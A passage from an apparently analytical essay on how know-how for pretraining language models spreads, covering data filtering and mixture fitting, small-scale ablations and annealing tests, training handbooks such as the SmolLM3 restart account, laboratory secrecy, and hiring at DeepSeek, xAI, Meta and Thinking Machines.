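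That cutoff kept 1.3 trillion tokens and, according to *EngGPT2* (2026), discarded about 92% of the data. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that a cutoff of 2 would have kept 5.4 trillion. A small model trained on the filtered dataset, FineWeb-Edu, scored 37% on MMLU instead of 33%, and 57% instead of 46% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The filter favoured pages about education and history over business, law, film and travel. The model was also worse at predicting Reddit posts and better at predicting Wikipedia and code.

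Penedo and colleagues expected better scores from removing near-copies across all 96 of their Common Crawl snapshots, but scores hardly changed. To find out why, they trained one model on what was left of a 2013 snapshot and another on the text they had removed from it, and found that the removed text was better. The remainder had more advertisements and lists of keywords, probably because good pages stay online and reappear in later snapshots. Removing duplicates within each snapshot separately gave better scores, so they did that instead. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes its training data, also knew that duplicated pages tend to be better, but handled this differently. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes removing three quarters of the web pages as duplicates and then repeating the best of the rest.

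Newer datasets often replace the single cutoff with many grades of quality. Olmo 3's engineers sorted web pages into 24 topics and 20 grades, which gave them 480 groups to sample at different rates. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares classifiers under one such sampling schedule and reports that the developer's own classifier was 1.35 times as compute-efficient as DCLM's on general web text. No standard definition of good text has emerged. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compares the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers on one snapshot and finds that their lists of the top 1,000 websites share only 368.

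### When a strict filter runs out of text

A strict filter leaves less text, so a long run has to repeat it. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) cites an earlier finding that developers can use the same data about four times before the returns fall off significantly. As a crude approximation, suppose that the first four passes count fully and later ones count for nothing. A run of T tokens on a dataset of U different tokens is then worth

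q × min(T, 4U)

where q is the value of one token. Take FineWeb-Edu's two cutoffs, and suppose that a token from the strict set is worth 1.5 tokens from the looser one. The 1.5 is an invented figure, but the dataset sizes are real.

| Training budget | Passes, cutoff 3 | Worth, cutoff 3 | Passes, cutoff 2 | Worth, cutoff 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 0.8 | 1.5 trillion | 0.2 | 1 trillion |
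| 5 trillion | 3.8 | 7.5 trillion | 0.9 | 5 trillion |
| 15 trillion | 11.5 | 7.8 trillion | 2.8 | 15 trillion |

The strict cutoff is better only for budgets of up to 7.8 trillion tokens. If its text were worth twice as much instead of 1.5 times as much, that limit would rise to 10.4 trillion.

An ordinary ablation would not show this. FineWeb's filter tests used 28 billion tokens, so they never had to repeat data, and the strict filter does better in such a test, however long the final run will be. To imitate a 15-trillion-token run, an engineer would have to shrink the strict dataset in proportion, to 2.4 billion tokens, and train on it 11.5 times.

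Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, used shrunken datasets of this kind. They made five filtered versions of a 670-million-token sample of raw web text, the strictest of which kept 2.1%. Raw text was the worst choice with little compute, but it gave a lower loss than all five in models of 330 million parameters or more that trained for long enough. Large models even benefited from extra pages whose words were in random order. By extrapolation, raw text would overtake RefinedWeb, a moderate filter that keeps 13%, at about 10³⁰ operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for today's largest runs. Filtering therefore still helps everyone who trains models now.

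Attempts to find a formula for how much data to keep at a given amount of compute have produced conflicting results. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) fits the best percentage as 0.006 × C^0.14, where C is training compute, which gives about 4% at 10²⁰ operations and 10% at 10²³. On a different pool of text, the best percentage at 10²³ was 30%. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports no clear trend with compute after allowing for noise. A developer can expect a longer run to need a looser filter, but has to find the cutoff by experiment.

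### Fitting the proportions

The same data sources can help or hurt a model depending on what they replace. Li and colleagues replaced a third of their web text with Wikipedia, books, research papers, code and forum answers. Scores rose by 2.2 points when the web text came from C4, an older dataset, and fell by 1.2 when it came from DCLM-Baseline.

Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, explain how the Allen Institute set Olmo 3's proportions. The engineers first train many small models, each on a different random mixture, and measure how well each one predicts the correct answers to a set of tests. The measure is an error, so lower is better. For each test they then fit the equation

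error = c + e^(A₁p₁ + A₂p₂ + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the sources, and c is a floor that no mixture can get below. A source that helps with the test has a negative A. Finally, a program searches for the shares with the lowest average predicted error.

Suppose the only two sources are code and web text, and p is the share of code. The fit gives an error of 0.5 + e^(−6p) on programming tests and 0.5 + e^(−(1 − p)) on general questions. The average error is 1.06 with 5% code, 0.82 with 40% and 0.85 with 60%, so the best share is about 40%.

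The developer may not have that much code. If code makes up 5% of the available text and the run is as long as all the text together, a 40% share means eight passes over the code. The search therefore needs a limit,

p ≤ kN / R

where N is the number of tokens in the source, R the length of the run and k the number of passes allowed. With k at 4, the share can't exceed 20%, and the predicted error is 0.88. In the final Olmo 3 mixture, code went from 137 billion available tokens to 409 billion, or three passes, and mathematical web pages had about four and a half. The engineers used only about half of the general web text.

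Earlier methods follow the same steps with different settings. *RegMix* (2024) made the approach well known. Chen and colleagues adapted their equation from Ye and colleagues' data mixing laws.

| | RegMix | Data mixing laws | Olmix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the small models | 1 million | 70 to 410 million | 30 million |
| Number of small runs | 512 for 17 sources | 20 for 7 sources | 75 for 24 sources |
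| Type of fit | Decision trees | Exponential equation | Exponential equation, one per test |
| Limit on repetition | No | No | Yes |

The first entry in the table is misleading. Chen and colleagues found that models of 1 million parameters ranked mixtures unreliably, with a correlation of 0.73 with the ranking at 1 billion, compared with about 0.89 for models of 15 million or more. They also read RegMix's public code and found that its "1 million" models were closer to 15 million. People who ran the code therefore got a suitable size without knowing it, which they would have missed by copying the number from the paper.

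They also found that the best type of equation depends on the number of small runs, which explains why earlier papers each reported a good fit for a different type. The exponential type fits best from about 75 runs upwards. The mixture with the lowest predicted error was not the best in practice, because the search favors mixtures whose error the equation underestimates. Penalizing mixtures far from the sources' natural proportions gave better models.

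The 75 small runs together take about 0.004% of the compute of Olmo 3's largest pretraining run, so compute is hardly an obstacle. Staff time may be an obstacle, because developers keep revising their data while they work. Chen and colleagues deal with this by freezing the proportions among sources that haven't changed and refitting only the rest. Over five revisions, this needed 74% fewer small runs and kept 95% of the improvement. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) describes a way to test more mixtures without training a model for each, by averaging the weights of existing models.

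### How often small trials pick the better data

All of these methods rely on small models to choose data for large ones. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) measured how often that works. The team trained models of 14 sizes on 25 datasets with three random seeds each, 1,050 models in all, and compared the datasets in pairs. Comparing models with 150 million parameters identified the dataset that was better at 1 billion parameters about 80% of the time, against 50% for random guessing. The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, so about 60 of those comparisons gave the wrong answer, although a mistake between two nearly equal datasets does little harm.

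Each small run needed about 2% of the compute of a large one. Eight formulas that extrapolated from several model sizes did no better for the same compute. Reliability depended heavily on the test. ARC's easier questions ranked datasets reliably with tiny models, while BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was almost useless until models reached full size. Small models fail nearly all programming problems, so the number they solve is no guide to the quality of the data. When Magnusson and colleagues instead measured the probability a model assigned to the correct program, the small runs picked the right dataset 80% of the time. The same change did not help with mathematics.

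The 80% also depends on the learning rate. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared DCLM-Baseline with a more strictly deduplicated version, using a small model and two similar, ordinary learning rates. DCLM-Baseline won at the lower rate and lost at the higher one. They explain this with an approximation for a single training step at learning rate η:

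change in loss ≈ −ηa + ½η²b

Here a measures how well the data's corrections agree with those that would improve the test loss, and b is a penalty from the curvature of the loss. Suppose one dataset has a = 10 and b = 100, and another has a = 8 and b = 40. At a learning rate of 0.01, the first dataset lowers the loss more (0.095 against 0.078), but at 0.1 the second does (0.6 against 0.5).

Wang and colleagues propose comparing datasets at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than normal, where the second term has little effect. Over 23 datasets, this raised the correlation between the small models' ranking and that of a larger, individually tuned model from below 0.75 to above 0.92. The low rate would produce a poor model, but it makes the comparison fairer. They object that *DataDecide* used the same settings for every dataset, whereas a company would tune the settings to the data it chose.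 Li and colleagues found that improvements from better data were largely independent of the training settings, perhaps because their datasets differed more. Neither *DataDecide* nor Wang and colleagues tested models above 1 billion parameters, so it remains unknown how often small trials mislead a frontier laboratory.

### Short final runs as tests

Some data is too scarce to have much effect when spread across trillions of training tokens. Olmo 3's engineers saved such sources for a final stage of 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the length of pretraining. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the equivalent stage for OLMo 2, in which the model trained on filtered web pages, reference works and a special mathematics collection while the learning rate fell.

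Developers also use annealing to test a data source. They take a saved checkpoint, replace part of the usual data with the new source, lower the learning rate to zero over a short run and compare the scores with those of a run without the new source. Meta did this for Llama 3, and the Allen Institute for AI did it for OLMo 2 and Olmo 3. The test takes little compute because most of the training is already done, and the model is already good enough for its scores to be informative.

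*KletterMix* (2026) documents one such test, of a German dataset. Its developers started five separate runs from the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 checkpoint and changed only the share of German text. Each run used eight GPUs and 12 billion tokens, which is 0.2% of the tokens in the original pretraining, so all five together used about 1%. A team without a large cluster can run this kind of test if someone else has published the checkpoint.

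A short run can't show what a source would do in the early stages of training, or how useful it would remain if repeated many times. For a longer, 300-billion-token version of OLMo 2's final stage, the engineers had to use their mathematics data four times to keep its share the same. The result also depends on what the checkpoint has already learned, so a source that fills a gap in one model may add nothing to another.

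Chance also affects the results of these experiments. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes annealing a model three times on the same data in different orders and averaging the weights. The average was always at least as good as any single run. A developer who tests a data source with only one run may credit the source for a gain that came from a lucky ordering.

### What the experiments leave to judgement

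People still have to choose the tests, and published methods cover part of that choice. *Signal and Noise* (2025) compares how well a test separates good models from bad ones with how much its scores fluctuate during a single training run. Some subsets with fewer than half of a test's questions were more reliable than the whole test. Olmo 3's engineers used the method to discard BoolQ, because models kept switching between mostly answering yes and mostly answering no. They also grouped tests automatically, using 23,000 scores from 70 models, but chose the number of groups by hand and moved a few tests between them.

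It takes more experience to recognise a gain that isn't real. Training on questions and answers can teach a model the format of a test and raise its score without improving the skill being tested. The Olmo 3 team kept such data out of early pretraining partly because its large effect on scores could hide the effects of other sources. The team also set aside four tests that it didn't run before the release. Leaked test questions can also inflate scores, but they don't always. Marin's leak lowered one score, and when Li and colleagues removed suspected MMLU questions from their data, the score rose from 51.8% to 52.7%. Gains from filtering are also open to doubt. Mohri and colleagues cite work by Saada and colleagues in which filtering with a quality classifier improved test scores but not the model's predictions of high-quality text.

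Experiments can't determine how much programming skill is worth a point of general knowledge. In the two-source example, counting the programming tests twice would move the best share of code from 40% to 50%. Chen and colleagues averaged 52 tests and counted each programming language and each MMLU subject group separately, so the number of tests on a subject set its weight. Penedo and colleagues made a similar choice when they picked a cutoff of 3. Someone who knows what the model's users need can make these choices better, but that knowledge comes as much from the product as from training runs.

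### Secrecy about data

Much of what outsiders don't know about training data is secret. Laboratories that describe their architecture in detail, and even release their parameters, often say little about their training text. Penedo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers often treat their methods of selecting data as "closely guarded trade secrets", and cited Llama 3 and Mixtral as open models with undisclosed datasets. Li and colleagues made the same complaint about Llama, Mistral and Gemma.

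In Collins's terms, this knowledge is concealed, because a short document could list the sources, cutoffs and proportions. When someone publishes such a recipe, others can use it at once. Olmo 3's engineers closely followed DCLM's filtering steps, and EngGPT2's developers trained on FineWeb-Edu.

Outsiders can also rediscover much by experiment. FineWeb's tests took about 80,000 GPU-hours and *DataDecide*'s about 820,000. At $2 per GPU-hour, they would cost $160,000 and $1.6 million, compared with $12 million for the main Apertus run. DCLM nearly matched Llama 3 8B on MMLU, which suggests that Meta's undisclosed recipe gave it little advantage in general knowledge at that size. Li and colleagues say their models were weaker at code and mathematics, where they had done less work on the data.

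## What handbooks and open reports pass on

Some engineers have published handbooks for the whole job as well as datasets and formulas. These handbooks test whether the know-how is tacit. If people can write it down, a competent reader should be able to train a good model from a handbook without talking to whoever wrote it. None of the physicists Collins interviewed had built a working TEA laser from written instructions alone.

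### From tuning advice to cluster manuals

Google's *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* (2023) is an early example. The playbook reports finding no comprehensive guide to getting good results from neural networks. It describes a "vast gulf" between experts and less skilled people using superficially similar methods, and admits that experts could not justify everything they did. Its advice is mainly about choosing hyperparameters and applies to neural networks in general.

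Stas Bekman knew nothing about large-scale training when Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face proposed that he lead the training of BLOOM. *Machine Learning Engineering Open Book* (2024) collects what Bekman learned from that project and a later 80-billion-parameter model. It includes scripts and commands that readers can copy, for example to test a network or find out why a job has stalled. Bekman compiled it mostly for his own use, but hoped others would learn from it because few people get the chance to do this work. He seems to have learned the job within a year or two, with help from the engineers behind DeepSpeed and Megatron-LM.

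Two manuals explain how to divide a model among many chips. *How to Scale Your Model* (Austin and colleagues, 2025) covers Google's TPUs and includes homework problems so readers can test their understanding. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* (Tazi, Mom and colleagues, 2025) covers GPUs, using results from over 4,000 experiments on up to 512 of them. Both teach a part of the work that readers can check by calculation, as in the earlier example of 8,960 TPUs. Austin and colleagues write that much of deep learning is still alchemy, but that making a model run efficiently doesn't have to be.

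Lecture courses cover some of the same material. Foreman (2026), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, taught people at Argonne National Laboratory who knew supercomputers but might be new to language models. One lesson covers a problem that arises just before training starts. Loading PyTorch requires looking up thousands of small files, and when 50,000 processes do this at once, they overload the shared file system. Foreman's free software copies the files to a few machines, which then copy them to others. It distributed the files to 4,096 machines in under 13 minutes.

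### SmolLM3's restart

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) covers the whole SmolLM3 project, including the mistakes. Hugging Face trained the 3-billion-parameter model on 11 trillion tokens, using 384 H100 GPUs for about a month. Its engineers ran over 100 ablations during development, some of which trained the full-size model on 100 billion tokens.

Training speed collapsed within hours of the launch. The engineers listed what had changed since the trials: the dataset was larger, the run had more steps, and some hardware might have failed. They found that the shared storage was nearly full and was repeatedly moving parts of the 24-terabyte dataset to slower storage. They copied the data to every machine, but the speed still dropped at intervals. The same drops appeared on any single machine, which ruled out faulty hardware. The drops shrank when the engineers set the length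 of the run to 32,000 steps instead of 3.2 million. The program that fed data to the chips was building an index that grew with the number of steps, so short trials had hardly shown the problem.

The engineers switched back to the data program they had used for their previous model, SmolLM2. The speed recovered, but the loss became noisier, which reminded them of a shuffling bug from years before. They found that the older program read each document's pieces in order, so one long, poor-quality file of code could fill a whole batch. They shuffled the data in advance and started again. Another team might have taken longer to suspect the shuffling, although anyone can now read about this case and Marin's.

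After two days, at about 1 trillion tokens, the engineers compared the new model's test scores with those of SmolLM2 at the same stage. SmolLM2 had scored higher, though it had only 1.7 billion parameters and a weaker data mixture. Without this comparison, the run would have looked healthy, because the new model's loss was still falling and its scores were still improving.

The SmolLM3 engineers had already tested every change to the architecture and data. The most obvious untested difference was tensor parallelism, which splits the arithmetic within each layer between chips. SmolLM2 had fitted on one GPU, but SmolLM3 needed two. The engineers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with the SmolLM3 recipe, once with the split and once without. The split version had a higher loss and lower test scores because both GPUs were using the same random seed to choose their starting weights.

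If each GPU draws its half of a layer from the same random numbers, every unit on one GPU can start with the same incoming and outgoing weights as a unit on the other. The two units then produce the same output for every text and receive the same correction at every step, so they remain copies unless something such as a rounding error separates them. While they remain copies, the model has less capacity than its size suggests. This would fit the engineers' observation that SmolLM3 was performing much like the smaller SmolLM2, though they say only that correlated starting weights made training less efficient.

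Within a day of noticing the gap, the engineers found the fault and fixed it by adding each GPU's number to the seed. Their earlier tests had missed it because all the full-size ablations also used tensor parallelism. Every option they compared had the same fault, so the results looked reasonable.

The restart and debugging took 46,080 GPU-hours, a sixth as many as the main run. At two dollars an hour, that is about $92,000, but a sixth of the Apertus run would cost $2 million at the same rate. Ablations took another 115,200 GPU-hours. In all, Hugging Face needed 58% more computing time than the main run alone, so a newcomer who budgets only for that run would not have enough.

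### Which kinds of knowledge fit on a page

Collins's five classes of tacit knowledge help explain which of these lessons a reader can use.

| Class | Example from the handbooks | What writing achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | How to divide a model among thousands of chips | Readers can apply it at once |
| Mismatched salience | Loading PyTorch on 50,000 processes | People from another field get a warning they would not have asked for |
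| Ostensive | What a failing loss curve looks like | Readers can compare their own curve with printed examples |
| Unrecognised | The shared random seed | Others can avoid the fault once somebody has found it |
| Uncognizable | Possibly, sensing which alarming curve will recover | Readers learn that the ability exists |

Tazi and colleagues wrote that knowledge of large-scale training had been "well kept within a handful big industry labs". Much of their manual therefore consists of former secrets, at least to outsiders, which were easy to pass on once somebody chose to.

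The seed fault had gone unnoticed in Hugging Face's own training framework, Nanotron. Users of the corrected version avoid it without having to read about it, but a team that writes its own framework could make the same mistake. The wider lesson, to compare a model split across chips with one that isn't, is also easy to write down and follow.

Reading loss curves is harder to teach. *Understanding Training Loss Patterns*, a chapter of Bekman's book, sorts spikes into three types by whether they recover quickly, slowly or never fully. But an operator doesn't yet know the type during a spike. Bekman writes that people develop an intuition for such patterns by studying many training curves, and that most of the chapter's explanations are educated guesses. This intuition may be impossible to explain, or people may just not have explained it yet.

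Advice to watch the loss would not have helped the SmolLM3 engineers, since their loss looked fine. They instead recommend running tests from early in training and comparing the scores with those of a similar model at the same stage. A team that has never trained such a model can ask other developers for saved checkpoints, and projects such as OLMo already publish theirs. Published checkpoints can replace some of the experience an established laboratory has, but somebody still has to decide whether a gap is large enough to discard a trillion tokens of training. Hugging Face's engineers restarted because they expected the original run to produce a model about as good as SmolLM2 at almost twice the cost.

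Even precise recommendations can fail in a new setting. In 2024, Aryabumi and colleagues advised developers to make code a quarter of their training data, because it also improved a model's reasoning in ordinary language. When Hugging Face tried this for SmolLM3, scores on English tests fell significantly. The engineers settled on 10% because they wanted the model to write code, though that share brought no measurable improvement on the English tests.

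Readers also have to catch the handbook's own slips. The *Smol Training Playbook* includes the settings for its standard ablation, which it describes as 45 billion tokens long. Multiplying the printed settings gives

3 × 8 × 16 × 4,096 × 20,000 ≈ 31 billion

Elsewhere the labels on the 32,000-step and 3.2-million-step settings are swapped. An engineer who has done this before would correct both without much thought, but a beginner could lose an afternoon. This is a small example of Duguid's point that a manual needs a reader who already knows how to interpret it.

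### What readers have managed to do

One researcher at the AI company Pluralis followed an open recipe, inspired mainly by SmolLM3's, to turn a pretrained model into one that can reason through problems. Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model* reports that the work took weeks on a single server. This is good evidence that a written recipe can be enough for the later stages of training, but not that it would be enough for pretraining, where the run is far longer and a single fault can stop thousands of chips.

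Foreman's group at Argonne has tried large-scale pretraining on a supercomputer with Intel chips. Foreman knows the handbooks and open reports unusually well, and publishes an edition of Bekman's book and refers to the OPT, BLOOM and GLM-130B records in the lecture. By August 2026 the group had trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 7.8 trillion tokens, and the more advanced of its two 20-billion-parameter runs was 13% complete.

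Its attempt at 80 billion parameters failed within 14 steps. The lecture advises engineers to try a range of learning rates on a short run, then choose the highest rate that leaves a safe margin before training diverges. The group tried a range of rates at this size, but of the three optimizers in Foreman's list of failures, the one whose range looked safest broke down first, at step 5. Foreman attributes the failures to using BF16 in such a wide model, not to poor tuning. He recommends raising the learning rate more gradually and capping the gradients, but the lecture's summary still listed the run as failed.

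The same group had more success turning its experience into software. One evening in May 2026, a run stopped after step 37 without an error message. Nobody was on duty, but after 30 minutes of silence a program shut the run down, replaced one machine by guesswork and restarted it. The software is public, so other operators can use this remedy without knowing how to diagnose a silent fault.

*Open Weights isn't Open Training* (2026) describes the trouble Workshop Labs had with public training code. Its engineers wanted to fine-tune Kimi K2 Thinking, a model whose parameters Moonshot had released, and found Hugging Face's software messy. In a follow-up, Addie Foote explains that the team added the model to PrimeRL, another open program, and checked the result against Moonshot's own service. They then changed how the program divided the model among chips and made many other improvements. Training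 on one server with eight H200 GPUs went from 125 tokens a second to 6,660, or 53 times as fast.

Some programmers replied that this was ordinary work for a research engineer, and that getting such code to run used to be much harder. If they are right, the skill is fairly common among engineers, even though people still needed it to use the released code. Others pointed out that people are free to repair open code. Foote was also announcing software that Workshop Labs was about to release, so the company had a reason to emphasise how poor the alternatives were. Fine-tuning on one server is also weak evidence about what it takes to keep a large pretraining run going.

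Hugging Face's engineers call training language models "a learning-by-doing discipline" and expect a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that does so every year. But they think two or three people with enough compute could now pretrain a model like Llama 3. Their own experience can't show how well a handbook works for people who don't know its author. They quote Bekman's book, for example, but Bekman worked at Hugging Face while training BLOOM.

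Nobody has run a trial comparing novice teams that read the handbooks, teams that train with experienced engineers, and teams that do neither. People who choose to read a 100-page manual may already be more capable than those who don't, and those who fail after reading it seldom write about it. A small trial would be affordable. Hugging Face's standard ablation takes a day and a half on eight H100s, or about $576 at two dollars per GPU-hour. Forty teams could each do ten such runs for roughly $230,000, looking for faults the organisers had planted in the code. Results from such small runs might not hold for a cluster of 10,000 chips.

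### Why the handbooks remain incomplete

Good handbooks take a lot of work. Hugging Face spent more than six months and a year of GPU time on the *Ultra-Scale Playbook*, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face explains how train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"*. It had some reason to do this, because it runs a platform for sharing models and datasets and benefits when more people make them. Cowan, David and Foray's argument implies that a laboratory selling access to its own model has much less reason to publish.

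In *Technical Writing with Unit Tests*, Jacob Austin gives several reasons why nobody had properly taught the subject of *How to Scale Your Model* before. Engineers have worked with more than 10,000 chips only since about 2018, and academics tend not to care about this kind of engineering. The big laboratories also keep some of it secret, "rightly" in Austin's view. Austin and colleagues wrote the book at Google DeepMind, so it may well leave out whatever Google considers most valuable, and outsiders can't tell whether it does.

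Written guidance also goes out of date. Google's tuning guide, by Godbole, Dahl, Gilmer and others, describes itself as a living document and asks readers to send corrections. A record of its public repository shows over 25,000 stars but no changes for about two years. Software can change much faster. Foreman's group, which keeps its own version of TorchTitan for Intel chips, merged 46 rounds of changes from the original in seven weeks. Any round could alter the random numbers used in training, so after each one the group repeats 50 training steps and accepts the update only if the loss, gradient norm and peak memory use exactly match the old values.

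Authors also leave out their failures. Google's team complained that papers skip the process behind a result in order to tell a cleaner story, and Hugging Face's engineers wrote that published reports "only show what worked". When laboratories don't explain what went wrong, students have to rely on rumours. Dwarkesh's *Pretraining parallelisms and failed runs* includes a study card of rumours about Llama 4 and two other models. Hugging Face could be frank about SmolLM3 because the model turned out well. Engineers more rarely present a run that is still failing, as Foreman did with the 80-billion-parameter model.

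## New entrants, hiring and pay

Companies had very different amounts of experience when they started training large models. If experience is the scarce input, teams without veterans should fail or take much longer, and teams that hire veterans should catch up. The comparison is rough because the companies also differ in chips, money and what they set out to build.

### DeepSeek's young staff

DeepSeek is the usual example of a lab that succeeded without veterans. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates a July 2024 interview in which the founder, Liang Wenfeng, described the staff as mostly new graduates, doctoral students close to finishing and people a few years out of university. Nobody on the team behind the V2 model had returned from abroad. Fortune (2025) quotes an earlier interview in which Liang said that hiring experienced people made sense for short-term goals.

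In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) checked press accounts of DeepSeek's staff against publication records. Of 201 authors of DeepSeek's first five papers whose affiliations they could trace, 111 had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had spent time at an American institution, 31 of them for one year. The median DeepSeek author had 249 citations, compared with 338 for the median author on a 2024 OpenAI report, but scored slightly higher on an index of consistently cited work. They concluded that the staff were more experienced than the press had suggested. In a June 2026 Hoover Institution update covering seven papers, 145 of 271 authors had spent their whole recorded careers in China.

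The catalogue behind these figures may have merged people who share a name. It places some DeepSeek authors at a Boston children's hospital and a drug company. It also shows Liang moving repeatedly between China and the United States, whereas the ChinaTalk interview stresses his purely local background. Citations are also a poor measure of whether someone has ever kept a large training run going.

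DeepSeek got that kind of experience from High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund. Fortune (2025) reports that Liang began buying thousands of Nvidia GPUs in 2021, before the American export controls. According to Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), the fund built a cluster of 1,100 GPUs and, two years later, one of about 10,000 A100s. DeepSeek had no veterans of OpenAI or Google, but when Liang founded it in 2023, he could draw on people who had already built large clusters.

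When Liang was asked what protects a company that publishes its inventions, he pointed to colleagues who "accumulate know-how" as they work. He said technology has no secrets, but copying it takes time and money. DeepSeek's memory-saving attention design began as one young researcher's idea, and a team needed months to make it work. That know-how gave DeepSeek a head start, and publishing the design then shortened the work for others, including Moonshot, which later used it in Kimi K2.

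Several people who had that know-how have since left. Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek无人创业*, names four core researchers who went to Xiaomi, Tencent, a self-driving company and ByteDance between November 2025 and April 2026. One of them, Guo Daya, had contributed to all of the first five papers. DeepSeek released V4 that April and claimed that it rivalled the leading American models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The release is only weak evidence that the company could spare them, since they may have done much of their work on V4 before leaving. Liang told investors that the biggest risk was failing to keep the team stable. Senior staff now hold share options in the company, which is worth over 500 billion yuan.

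By September 2026 DeepSeek was looking for experienced people after all. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Unicorn DeepSeek Is on the Hunt for 150 Engineers* reports that it wanted people with two to ten years in the industry. Tao (2026), in *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications*, adds that none of the posts was in research. They covered online services, data engineering and systems for running AI agents, so they are better evidence about the experience needed to serve many users than about the experience needed for pretraining.

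### Veterans at new companies

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with researchers from Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, including Greg Yang, first author of *Tensor Programs V*, which explained how to carry settings from small models to large ones. The company built a cluster in Memphis that started with 100,000 Nvidia GPUs, and in February 2025 it released Grok 3, its first model to compete with the leaders. DeepSeek had released its reasoning model, R1, a month earlier. A team of veterans with far more chips therefore took about as long as DeepSeek did, though the difference in chips is uncertain. DeepSeek acknowledged having 10,000 A100s, while the analyst Dylan Patel guessed, in ChinaTalk's introduction, that it had access to 50,000 newer ones.

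Arcee AI is closer to an ordinary company relying on public code. It had mostly adapted other developers' models before it trained its own, and by its account the whole Trinity family took six months and $20 million. Arcee also paid partners for skills it lacked, one to prepare the training data and another to provide the cluster. The resulting model was sound, and Arcee compared it with open models such as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rather than with the leading models. Arcee had far less compute than the leading developers, which alone could explain why it didn't aim higher.

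That excuse is less available to Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, started in early 2025 with several colleagues from OpenAI. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) introduced its first model trained from scratch, which uses 41 billion of its 975 billion parameters for each token and learned from 45 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took

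6 × (4.1 × 10¹⁰) × (4.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations

or more than eight times as many as Trinity Large. The company admitted that Inkling was not the best model available, Constantin (2026), in *Thinking Machines Inkling*, reports. Its successor scored 31 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one number, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026). Artificial Analysis's November 2026 page on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 gives that model 65. The gap exaggerates what the veterans lacked, because Inkling 2 Small is a small model and the company wants customers to adapt its models to their own needs. Still, experience at OpenAI had not brought the team to the frontier in 21 months.

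### What Meta's recruits achieved

Meta knew how to run a very large cluster before it began recruiting from rivals, but Llama 4 still disappointed. If Meta lacked know-how in 2025, it was know-how about models and data rather than machines.

Meta then paid billions in a deal with the data supplier Scale AI that brought in its chief executive, Alexandr Wang (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). Meta also hired researchers from its competitors. Its *Muse Wonder* (2026), published fourteen months into what it calls a ground-up overhaul, announced two models with state-of-the-art results on agent tasks. However, Artificial Analysis's November report on Muse Ember, a cheaper Meta model, gives Muse Wonder a score of 44, 21 points below Claude Fable 5.2. That score is for the standard model, not the stronger Muse Wonder Full.

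Meta replaced its leadership, rebuilt its software and trained the models in a new gigawatt-scale data centre in the same period, so outsiders cannot tell how much the recruits contributed. Meta attributes Muse Wonder Full's success on unfamiliar tasks to larger and stronger base models, which take both compute and skill to make.

| Company | Experience at the start | Computing power | Progress |
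|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Mostly recent graduates; High-Flyer had run clusters | 10,000 A100s acknowledged | Competitive in about a year and a half |
| xAI | Veterans of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft | 100,000 GPUs at first | Competitive in about two years |
| Arcee | Adapting other companies' models; two specialist partners | 2,048 B300s | Solid open model, not at the frontier |
| Thinking Machines | Veterans of OpenAI | 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations for Inkling | Behind the leaders after 21 months |
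| Meta, after its overhaul | Its own engineers and recruits from rivals | Gigawatt-scale data centre | Closer, but well behind after 14 months |

DeepSeek did not need people with years at a leading laboratory, and having them was not enough for Thinking Machines. But every company in the table had staff, a parent or partners who had already done part of the work, so none was a true novice. The table also leaves out companies that gave up. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) quotes a recruiter who thinks only about a dozen Chinese companies can still sustain heavy spending on pretraining. The recruiter attributes this to a cooling market for general models. Only an inside account could show whether some of the other companies also found the work too hard.

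### Researchers who keep moving

Thinking Machines has also lost many of its veterans. Lilian Weng left in the summer of 2026, the fourth co-founder to go within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, and was reportedly returning to OpenAI. Luke Metz had already gone back to OpenAI and then moved to Meta in August. Barret Zoph went to OpenAI and then to Google DeepMind, according to Jiqizhixin's *被开除的Thinking Machines CTO，又离开OpenAI回谷歌了* (2026). Statsenko's *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* reports that a third of the team had left by November, yet the company was preparing to raise $5 billion.

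Metz and Zoph left before Inkling came out, so the company finished its first large model without them. Either they had already passed on what the remaining staff needed to know, or the staff knew it too.

Meta also has trouble keeping people. Several of its prized recruits soon left, some of them for OpenAI. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Tulloch, one of the best-paid employees in the industry and another former member of Thinking Machines, delayed leaving until Meta launched its Muse assistant. Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic within a month. In China, nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's model-building unit in a year, and about 30 of them joined Tencent.

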